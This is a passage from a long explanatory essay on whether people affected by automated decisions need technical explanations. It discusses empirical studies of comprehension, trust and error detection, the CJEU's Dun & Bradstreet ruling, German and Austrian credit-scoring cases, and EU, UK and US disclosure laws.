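Yaojun needs to know whether the model used his blood disorder, thalassaemia, as a feature. If it didn't, he has a relevant fact that the model did not use. If it did, the model may already have learned that diet affects such patients differently, and his argument would be much weaker. A list of features would show whether the disorder was included. To check whether the model had learned this difference, the hospital could run his case again with and without the diagnosis. Behm might benefit from the test's scoring key. If the answers that counted most against him were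 about mood swings, he could more easily connect the score to his illness.

Court cases suggest that people can successfully challenge an automated decision without seeing inside the model, if they have some evidence of how it behaves. Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, 120 of which had been resolved. Claimants who obtained no evidence about the system won 1 of 11 resolved cases. Those with partial access, meaning they had its outputs or could infer patterns but did not have its inputs or logic, won 56 of 58. In one 2023 case, the EEOC obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after showing from the pattern of rejections that its hiring software filtered out older applicants.

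Claimants with full access won 45 of 51 cases. All six losses were against online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what their users post. The quality of the organisation's own explanation made no visible difference. Among claimants with some access to evidence, those who received a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 cases, and those who received none won 33 of 35. The four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no other evidence all lost.

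These figures show that dozens of claimants succeeded without learning the model's logic, but they don't show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart warns that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, which keeps many of the weakest out of court. Stewart also coded every case alone and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if they couldn't. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how strong the case already was.

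In a well-known 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, in sentencing a man named Loomis. Stewart argues that Loomis had no way to challenge the score without knowing how it weighted its inputs. However, Loomis also could not compare his treatment with that of similar defendants, and that comparison might have helped him as much as knowing the weights.

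### Whether laypeople can be expected to know this

Thomas Grote has also argued, with Norbert Paulo in *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), that explanations demand too much of the people who receive them. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, interpreting an explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and domain knowledge, which laypeople cannot be presumed to have. Laypeople are therefore unlikely to understand the logic of a decision well enough to make real use of it. Grote and Paulo prefer a "medical model", in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe.

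Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, pointed out that access to the code is not enough for most people, because they lack the technical literacy to use it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned that individual privacy rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, and that information about a model's logic can give people the false impression that they have a remedy.

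Explanations written for laypeople can also contain terms they don't understand. In an experiment described in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of individual results for patients. About a fifth relied on medical terms, such as "microaneurysms", that patients were unlikely to understand. Explanations also commonly contained machine learning jargon such as "confusion matrix", but a developer who removes this jargon still has to explain the medicine.

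The strength of the objection depends on the error. It hardly applies to Aisha, who needs only her record and her own finances. It is strongest when a model is unsound for everyone, and Huang and Grote agree that experts have to check for that. The dispute is about people like Behm and Yaojun. Huang and Grote concede that a counterfactual can be easy to understand and still hard to recognise as evidence. They think contesting a decision takes more statistical and domain knowledge than recourse, for which people mainly need to know what they could change in their own lives.

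In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. Aisha's case partly supports them, since a copy of her record would be enough. Behm's case is harder to dismiss, because a test that screens out people with his condition can do so at every employer that uses it. It is also hard to know how rare such cases are, because people who don't realise something went wrong don't complain.

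The main reply to the literacy objection is that people can get help. Vredenburgh agrees that it is neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to work all this out alone for every institution they deal with, and proposes free experts and advocates. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who would help people query the model repeatedly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that an agency's AI system could provide some of this help by telling claimants about deadlines and evidence that would strengthen an appeal, with safeguards to stop the agency from using its explanations to discourage appeals.

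An adviser can supply the law, the statistics and the medicine, but has to get the personal facts from the decision subject, who may not know which ones matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache. She knows her daily life better than anyone else, but a doctor has to ask questions to bring out the relevant detail. Similarly, Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have realised it was relevant to a personality test.

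This is also a reason not to rely on the medical model alone. An independent institution could confirm that the hospital's model is accurate for 95% of patients without learning that Yaojun has thalassaemia, and it could approve the bank's model without noticing that Aisha's record is wrong. Someone has to compare the decision with the facts of the person's life. The person can leave much of this to an adviser, but first she needs enough information to suspect that something is wrong. Behm got that information from a friend, not from any of the employers that rejected him.

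## What studies show people understand and want to know

Researchers can judge the fictional applicant's letter in four ways. They can measure comprehension by asking her to predict what the bank would decide if she had less debt. They can measure satisfaction by asking whether she finds the letter clear and thinks she understands it. They can measure trust by asking whether the bank should keep using the model. They can measure error detection by putting a mistake in the letter and seeing whether she notices it.

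People often confuse satisfaction, trust and understanding. For example, falsely telling a loan applicant that she would be approved with an income of 45,000 could satisfy her and win her trust while giving her a false belief about the model.

### What people ask when they can ask anything

One way to find out whether people want technical detail is to let them ask questions. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) did this in *Information That Matters*, interviewing 24 people who had little or no experience with AI. Half of them, mostly job-seekers and job counsellors, considered a model that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to score people's chances of finding work. The other half, mostly retired people and care workers, considered a wristband that detects falls. Participants had to vote on whether to introduce the system, but could first question a researcher for 30 minutes.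 For the last 15 minutes, they also had a list of questions that AI developers and designers ask.

Participants asked 388 questions. Of these, 187 were about the system's specifications, such as its features, errors and limits. Another 89 were about using it, 69 about the background to its introduction, and 43 about the data. Many of the technical questions came up only after participants had seen the list, so these counts may overstate the demand for technical detail. Fourteen questions were about the meaning of a machine learning term, and the list had often prompted them. One job-seeker did not understand what it meant to train a system on data.

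People asked some technical questions without prompting. They asked 28 questions about the employment model's features, including how much a feature counted and why the developers had included it, mostly before they saw the list. They also asked about errors and limitations unprompted. These topics are parts of a technical explanation, but a short plain summary could cover most of them.

People also wanted to know things that neither a formula nor a list of reasons contains. They asked why the agency wanted the model, whether counsellors would still talk to job-seekers, and how someone could get a mistake corrected. Only six questions were about how the system would handle a particular case. But the participants were voting on whether a whole system was justified, and none of them had received a decision. Someone who has just been refused a loan would probably ask more about her own case,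 so these counts are weak evidence of what people need for recourse or for contesting a decision.

In one interview, a counsellor asked what the feature "regional labour market" meant. The researcher explained that it showed how many jobs were available, but also stood in for where the person lived. The counsellor called this quite discriminatory. This plain answer was enough to expose a possible problem, because the counsellor needed to know that the model used the feature and what it measured, but not how much weight it had.

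### Whether technical detail improves comprehension

The most direct test is *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), in which 199 people used different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some interfaces gave a "white-box" explanation, which shows the algorithm's inner workings, and some were interactive. Both features improved people's comprehension. Interactivity helped more but took people longer.

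So laypeople can learn from a technical explanation, at least when it is designed for them. But the result may not carry over to other settings. In 2022, Bove and colleagues tested an interactive explanation in a car insurance scenario. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, reports that it made people more satisfied but did not improve their comprehension. The two experiments differed in their controls as well as their subject, though. Cheng's team gave people sliders to adjust, while Bove's team mainly let them sort and display features.

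Kölmel and colleagues also point out a flaw in many comparisons of this kind. People who use an interactive explanation often see more information about the model, so they may learn more because of that information rather than because they are in control. The team's experiment, published in 2026, tried to separate the two effects.

In one study, researchers recruited 64 students in Karlsruhe, all in technical subjects and about half in computer science. The students had to work out how a model used five features, labelled only A to E, to sort cases into two classes. They had 30 minutes to study ten cases and could ask for as many sets of counterfactuals as they liked. Settings in the software determined which features the counterfactuals changed. These settings were fixed for one group, and the software varied them at random for another. The last group controlled them with sliders and could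 exclude features altogether.

Afterwards the students named the features that mattered, predicted the results for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a result. The groups scored 7.7, 7.7 and 7.4 out of 10, and the differences were not significant. The students with sliders reported the most frustration and rated their own understanding at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 in the group with fixed settings.

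This is weak evidence against technical detail, because the sliders controlled which counterfactuals appeared and did not reveal more of the model's workings. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the experiment can't show how much the counterfactuals themselves helped. With only about 21 students in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit. If technically trained students find such controls frustrating, a typical loan applicant may find them even more so. Kölmel and colleagues cite another experiment by Bove's team, from 2023, in which people understood a loan model better when they could explore several counterfactuals instead of one. A bank might therefore help the applicant more by adding a second or third counterfactual to her letter than by giving her controls.

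Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together?*, gave much more detailed material to people with no technical background. They used the Austrian employment model again and recruited 43 people, 12 working alone and 31 in eight groups. The material was 36 sheets of paper, each with a question and a short answer, covering the data, the details of the system, its use and its context at three levels of detail. Participants could also ask for the exact weight of each feature.

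Participants then answered four questions about Harald, a fictional job-seeker: whether he could change the data stored about him, whether he could appeal, what support he would get, and how the model would rate his chances of finding work (high, medium or low). Those who worked alone got about 3.2 of the four right on average, and those in groups about 2.2.

The weights were useful only for the question about Harald's chances. Participants working alone often calculated his exact score, which none of the groups managed, but a rough estimate was enough to answer correctly. The answers about his data, his support and his right to appeal were on other sheets and required no arithmetic. A real job-seeker would probably need those answers at least as much as the score.

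Differences in time and education, rather than working alone, may explain most of the gap between individuals and groups. Individuals had 40 minutes for the reading and the questions, while groups had 30. Eleven of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the people in groups.

The two groups of mainly job-seekers had the most trouble with the material, although they were most similar to the people the model would have scored. One member gave up on a question, saying "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she could understand every word but not the context. In a better-educated group, members looked for the exact weights and could not work out why they differed from the simplified version. Even when extra detail is optional, then, some people get lost in it or stop trying.

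Feature attribution has not worked well for laypeople either. In a large survey about a financial robo-adviser, which Schmude and colleagues cite, SHAP explanations did not improve users' understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice.

None of these experiments compared a good plain letter with the same letter plus a technical explanation, which is the choice that matters most to the applicant's bank. Cheng's team showed that seeing a model's inner workings can help, but did not show how much it adds for someone who already has the main reasons for the decision, her data and a counterfactual.

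### Whether people feel informed

Asking people whether they understand something is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In the 24 interviews about the employment model and the wristband, only four people rated their understanding higher after half an hour of answers, and six rated it lower. Nine became more confident in their vote. One job-seeker said the conversation had made it clear that they did not understand the system.

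The study with the 36 sheets had a similar result. Twelve people rated their understanding higher afterwards, 11 rated it lower, and 20 did not change it. One participant gave the same rating twice but called the second "much more informed". Four others rated their understanding at 4 out of 5 but then answered only one of the four questions about Harald correctly. A lower rating can be a good sign if someone has learned enough to see what is missing.

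This makes it hard to interpret studies that ask only what people like. In a test with only seven participants, *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, charts with a general text, and charts with a text adapted to the reader's background. The laypeople felt they understood more with each step, while experts wanted the text to be short. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people who were shown why a system had classified a product review as fake strongly preferred explanations in sentences to highlighted words, because the highlighting left them to work out the reasoning themselves.

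Both studies support plain language over raw technical output. But participants in the study of fake reviews said they trusted the system's decision more because the sentences were detailed and coherent, and sentences can be just as detailed and coherent when the decision is wrong.

Legal experts were not satisfied with technical output either. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked specialists in data protection law and AI to imagine advising a bank whose model had refused a customer a loan. The experts judged several explanations of the refusal. The researchers contacted about 30 people, of whom nine completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews.

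Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: SHAP charts for the customer, a table of counterfactuals from the tool DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the method LORE. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They liked the chart of the whole model least, and one expert wrote that a user would need extra training to interpret it.

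The experts had mixed opinions of the other explanations. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the refusal, and one noted that they let the customer check the bank's data. But most thought the counterfactuals were inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert said of the customer's SHAP charts that people can contest a decision even if they don't understand the explanation, because it shows them where to ask further questions. Several experts recommended plain written text.

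Even participants who found the technical output confusing wanted some technical facts. They complained that information was missing about both the customer and the model. Some wanted to know which factors had counted in the customer's case, while others asked about the training data or the percentage at which the bank treated someone as high-risk.

The study is too small to show what legal experts in general think, and it included no bank customers. The experts also had no well-written letter for comparison. Their answers are a good reason not to send customers the unedited output of standard tools, but they don't show that a plain letter would tell a lawyer everything she needs to know.

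### Whether explanations change trust

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 short scenarios about algorithms. Half had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant, and half had high stakes, such as selecting job candidates or setting priorities for medical care. For each scenario, they rated how likely they were to trust the algorithm and recommend it to others. They also answered 14 questions testing their knowledge of statistics.

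In one study, people who knew more about statistics trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when they were high. The researchers think this is because these people recognise that a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong in an individual case. This explanation is plausible, but the study only measured an association. The scenarios were also fictional, so nobody can say how much trust the algorithms deserved.

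The researchers tested whether explanations matter by adding a sentence to half of the scenarios each person read. In the hiring scenario, they wrote that the software used clustering techniques and predicted well. Overall, adding a sentence made no difference to trust.

This finding is weak evidence about technical explanations. A sentence that names a statistical method explains almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the jargon may have been too difficult, and they did not test whether anyone understood it. In the hiring scenario, participants also imagined themselves as the employer using the software, not the candidate it rejected.

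*In AI We Trust?* (2019), an older study, had the opposite result. Information about how developers had trained and tested a model had a large effect on trust. Participants also trusted readable models more than opaque ones, whether the stakes were high or low. Perhaps people care more about a model's training and testing than about the name of its method. But Cheng's team found that trust stayed the same even when people understood the admissions algorithm better, so knowing more doesn't always increase trust.

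*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) gave people a system that supposedly judged how positive or negative their writing was but actually responded at random. Users nevertheless came to trust it, and the researchers concluded that people may trust an algorithm far too much if someone presents it as intelligent.

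### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly. With no explanation, half of each group contests the refusal, so the bank hears from 10 of the people it wrongly refused and 40 of the others. If a persuasive letter reduces both rates to 20%, only 4 of the 20 contest. People now accept more decisions, but the bank's mistakes are less likely to be discovered. A useful letter would make wrongly refused people more likely to contest than the others. For example, 16 of the 20 might contest, but only 16 of the other 80.

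To tell these letters apart, researchers have to compare how people respond to correct and incorrect decisions. Bansal and colleagues did this in a 2021 study with more than 1,500 participants. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people who received an explanation with each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong. However, those participants were using AI as an adviser. Someone who has been refused a loan has a stronger motive to look for mistakes, and knows facts about herself that could reveal one.

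*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) provides the best evidence that seeing the model itself can help. The researchers asked law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students objected mainly to race and gender, and considered time in jail and missed court dates the most relevant. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two features the students wanted.

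The model was a short set of if-then rules, so a person could read it. Forty-one students saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to put it into use. Every explanation matched at least 97% of the model's decisions.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
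| An explanation that included none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that included jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and gender and still match the model's decisions because other features are correlated with them. The misleading explanations therefore matched the decisions well, but they hid the model's use of race and gender, which the students objected to. Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences between the groups were very large.

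Almost all the students who read the model's actual rules rejected it, which supports giving people a technical explanation. But the explanation that included race and gender worked just as well. The students needed to learn that the model used these features, and a bank could tell its customers that in one plain sentence. However, students who saw only a misleading explanation could not tell what it left out, and people given any selective reason have the same problem.

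Six more students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that letting people ask their own questions can make up for not showing them the rules.

The discussions about the Austrian employment model also suggest that technical detail can expose a design people object to. In one group, a participant had supported the model until seeing its feature weights, which favoured men over women and counted care duties only against women. All three members who had supported the model then changed their votes. In another group, an example had a similar effect without any weights. The model gave a male cleaner with only compulsory schooling a 52% chance of finding work, and a woman with a degree who worked in IT a 30% chance.

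A group of retired people paid little attention to the details of the system, even though they were available, and three of the four members switched from opposing the model to supporting it. One of them thought the agency would introduce it anyway. Since people can reasonably disagree about such a model, Schmude and colleagues could not count a vote for or against it as a mistake. Their results show that seeing the weights can change people's minds, but not that it makes them better at spotting wrong decisions.

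In the parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), interactive charts about fairness reduced social biases among participants, who made decisions with the help of AI. The charts also made the system harder to use, though its usability score of 65 was still acceptable. These results support giving such charts to officials, who will use them repeatedly and so have more opportunity to learn to read them than a prisoner who receives one decision.

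Of all the outcomes, these studies measured error detection least, especially for decision subjects. Cheng's and Kölmel's teams tested whether people could predict a model's output, but not whether they could recognise a bad decision. State's team included one customer whom the model had wrongly classified as high-risk and one it had classified correctly. The experts' answers hardly differed for the two customers, but they had been asked to assess the explanations, not to find the mistake.

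A direct test would put participants in the position of applicants refused by a bank. Each would receive a personal history and a refusal, and some refusals would rest on a wrong record or a forbidden feature. One group would get only a letter giving plain reasons, a second would get the letter and their file, and a third would get the letter, the file and the model's formula. The researchers would then count how many wrong and how many correct refusals each group contested. If the third group was no better than the second at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, a bank could reasonably leave out the formula.

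## What the law requires organisations to tell the person

Lawmakers and judges have had no results from any such test to guide them in deciding what organisations must tell people. In the EU, the main rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes an automated decision about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant the formula, the reasons for one decision, or only a general description of the system. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on the question in a case about a phone contract.

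### A refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company because CK couldn't tell from the information she had been given how the company had arrived at her score.

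The ruling became final, but CK got nothing from it. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the city's decision before a Vienna court, which then had to work out exactly what Dun & Bradstreet owed her. The court appointed an expert, who considered this the minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
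- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

SCHUFA's table for credit cards uses such intervals, so a seven-month-old card and an eleven-month-old card both earn 14 points. At the fictional bank, the applicant would get the formula, her data, and her values of 1.2 for income, −1.0 for debt and −0.6 for the move. She could add these three values to the constant of −0.5 to get her score of −0.9.

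The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer. Checking these could involve other people's data, so the Vienna court also asked the CJEU how to protect those people's privacy.

The Vienna court asked whether CK must be able to verify what Dun & Bradstreet told her, because it feared that the right to information would be worthless if companies could give false answers. It had good reason to ask, since the information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month.

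### What the EU court decided

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. This right is mainly meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to understand from it which of her personal data the company used. A company does not meet this standard by merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail. It also can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculations are complicated.

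The CJEU suggested that, in a case like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

The right to an explanation is separate from the right to see one's data, which another part of Article 15 covers. Someone like Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt ratio on file, can find the mistake by using her right to see her data. CK can also use that right to obtain the credit profile that the phone company received, if it differs from the one Dun & Bradstreet showed her. The company would then have to explain the difference between the two results.

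Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's data has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of the protected information the person may see.

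### Whether this rules out technical detail

Legal commentators read the judgment differently. Hirsch (2025), in *Das Bonitätsprüfungsunternehmen muss seinen Algorithmus nicht offenlegen, aber erläutern*, concludes that a scoring company must explain its algorithm but need not disclose it. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *ECJ on scoring* (2025), expects companies to provide detailed information on the data and formulas they use.

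The judgment supports Hirsch on the formula. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. But the court objected to a complex formula only because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. That objection doesn't apply to a formula that comes with a clear explanation, or to one as simple as SCHUFA's table of points.

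The part of the judgment on trade secrets also suggests that some technical detail can be relevant. If companies only ever had to give a few plain reasons, an authority would seldom need to decide how much of a trade secret the person may see. A court might decide, for example, that CK should see the value she received for each factor but not the formula used to calculate it.

The court requires what is partly a technical explanation in plain words, because the "procedure and principles" that a company applies are part of the model. The single sentence that exposed the mistake in the Australian benefits calculation is as concise and intelligible as the court requires.

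The judgment allows technical detail but does not entitle everyone to it. The most natural reading is that a person should get whatever detail she needs to contest the decision, in a form she can understand. A counterfactual may be enough for many people. If the fictional bank's counterfactual mentioned only income, the bank would still have to say which data it used, so the applicant would at least learn that her recent move played some part.

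The judgment leaves CK without a sure way to check the explanation. Dun & Bradstreet breaks the law if it describes a procedure other than the one it applied. CK can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs from the company, but she would first have to suspect that the explanation was false.

### What national courts have ordered

On 28 May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the CJEU's judgment to another person's similar complaint. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had answered his request for information in 2018 with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged only during the court case that the agency had given other companies a rating of 2.02 for him, meaning very good creditworthiness.

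The agency eventually explained some of its method. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), an earlier order in the same case, summarises its explanation. The rating drew on payment problems, insolvencies, data about connected companies, and personal details such as age and training. Income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most. People with a good payment record who were authorised to practise a particular occupation received ratings between 1 and 3. Within that range, the agency rated young people worse because it assumed they were more likely to default. It considered further details of the weighting, especially the calculation, to be an essential business secret.

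This account is in fairly plain language and says that being young counts against people. But it describes ratings in general, so the man couldn't tell from it how much his own age had affected his rating of 2.02, or what rating he would have had in a different occupation.

The court gave the agency four weeks to explain how it had used his data. It rejected the agency's secrecy claim because the agency had not said which information was secret and, despite repeated requests, had not handed that information over for review. The agency also had to say more precisely what it used each kind of data for, since some of the data came from address publishers and marketing companies.

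A German court has been more specific about what such an explanation must contain. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the case began in 2018, when a customer applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". TeamBank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. When the customer asked for an explanation, SCHUFA listed the types of data it generally uses.

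The data protection authority in the state of Hesse accepted this in 2020, but the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden did not. In November 2025 it decided that SCHUFA must:

- identify the data it actually used for this score, including any data about the neighbourhood;
- rank them by their influence on the result;
- explain why they help to predict whether someone will repay;
- describe how changes in the data would alter the score;
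- explain why a score of 85.96% counted as a high risk.

SCHUFA can do all of this in plain words. The third item is especially useful because it gives the customer something to challenge, as does the reason Vredenburgh wants organisations to give for using a feature. The ranking will be harder to interpret because a different factor can come first when the comparison changes, as the fictional bank's three comparison groups showed. SCHUFA should therefore also tell the customer what it compared the data with.

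The Wiesbaden court allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula, exact weights and statistical comparison groups secret, and also allowed an appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had protected much the same information in 2014, under an older data protection law. According to Blasek (2025), the Federal Court ranked the secrecy of the formula and weights above people's interest in transparency. The Wiesbaden court no longer accepted the secrecy of the exact weights as a reason to withhold the factors' order of importance.

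By the time of the ruling, SCHUFA had announced the new score with its published table of points, so the court saw no convincing reason for secrecy about the old one. The new score gives customers most of what CK's expert asked for, but the published formula is useful to them only if the lender used that score. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, reports that only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's older scores had switched by March 2026, and that both versions will remain available until the end of 2028. Someone could therefore correctly calculate that her new score is good and still be refused a loan because of an older score that draws on about 250 pieces of data.

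### Who has the right to an explanation

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply: an organisation must have made a decision, it must have done so solely by automated means, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The rules don't apply if a member of staff seriously considers the case, but they still apply if that person approves every score without looking at it.

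These conditions used to leave a gap between lenders and credit agencies. According to Blasek, a bank could say that it had not calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had not made the decision, so the applicant got only general information. The CJEU largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although the phone operator had turned her down.

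Courts still have to decide how heavily a company relied on a score. TeamBank argued that SCHUFA's score was only one factor among many, but the Wiesbaden court considered its influence sufficient. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the German regional court LG Bayreuth made this easier for the person affected. If a company pays an agency for scores, the court presumes that they had a decisive influence on the company's decision unless someone proves otherwise.

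The person must still show that there was a decision. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a complaint by a man whose credit rating a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Mail-order companies use such ratings to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments, and may automatically refuse customers with poor ratings. The data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain its logic, and a lower court dismissed the agency's challenge because the rating generally played a decisive part in how customers were treated. The higher court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about this man or that it had affected him significantly.

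This is a reasonable reading of a right that exists to help people contest decisions. But it puts the burden on people who may not know that a decision was made. If an online shop doesn't offer someone payment by invoice, he may never find out that a score was the reason. This reading also makes the May 2025 ruling look less secure, because the person in that case had a very good rating and the agency maintained that he had suffered no serious disadvantage.

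On the same day, the court decided a second case about the statistics that go into a score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a man who wanted to see the statistical values that a credit agency had used to rate him. He argued that they were his personal data because the agency had chosen them by his age and address. The court held that his score is personal data, but that a general statistic, which may be the same for many people, does not become his personal data because the agency used it to calculate the score. So in Austria a person can't get the technical inputs of a model just by asking for a copy of his data. The court did not decide whether the agency might have to reveal such statistics as part of explaining its logic.

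Even a good explanation doesn't make an automated decision lawful. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had broken the law by using fully automated scoring in the case of a customer who couldn't get an energy contract. A redacted decision published by noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, treats the automated calculation and transmission of a score and the failure to explain the logic as separate violations.

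The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EU data protection authorities have read the current text as a ban with exceptions, and the Commission wants to replace that reading. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, noted in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the proposals go well beyond technical adjustments, and it expected negotiations to take at least two to three years. Until lawmakers agree on a new text, CK's case remains the main guide to what people can demand.

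### What other laws offer

Other laws also require organisations to explain decisions, but they differ in when the duty applies and what the person can get.

| Law | Start date | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | A lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and a human review |
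| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Depends on rules postponed to 2 December 2027 | An organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | In force since the 1970s | A lender refuses credit, among other cases | The specific main reasons |
| California's rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | A business uses technology to replace human judgement in a significant decision | The purpose, logic and outcome, on request |
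| Colorado's SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Automated technology contributes to an adverse decision about something important, such as a job or a loan | A plain account of the technology's role, and a chance to correct data and get a human review |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | An organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it |

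If the fictional applicant lives in the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive should help her most. Its protections apply if the bank used automated processing to assess her, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. She can ask the bank for a clear explanation, give her own view, and have the bank review both the assessment and the decision. The bank also has to tell her about the automated processing when it rejects her. But the directive does not cover mortgages, so Aisha would still have to rely on the GDPR. The directive also takes effect through national laws, which may differ in detail.

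The directive requires an explanation of the logic and risks of the processing, but it does not mention a formula. Courts will probably look to CK's case to decide what "logic" means here. The word "risks" could add a new duty. For instance, a bank might have to tell the applicant that its model sometimes rejects people who would have repaid, which neither a counterfactual nor a ranking would reveal.

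The EU's AI Act separates the two kinds of explanation most clearly. Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act reserves most technical information for authorities and the organisations that use the system. The developer must document the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results, and keep this documentation ready for the authorities, who can demand the source code if they can't check the system any other way. Organisations that use the system get instructions that cover its accuracy and limits.

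This documentation resembles the bundle that the bank could have sent its applicant with the formula. The Act requires companies to produce it but does not entitle the applicant to read it. EU lawmakers evidently thought that the applicant needs the reasons for the decision, while an authority needs information about the model.

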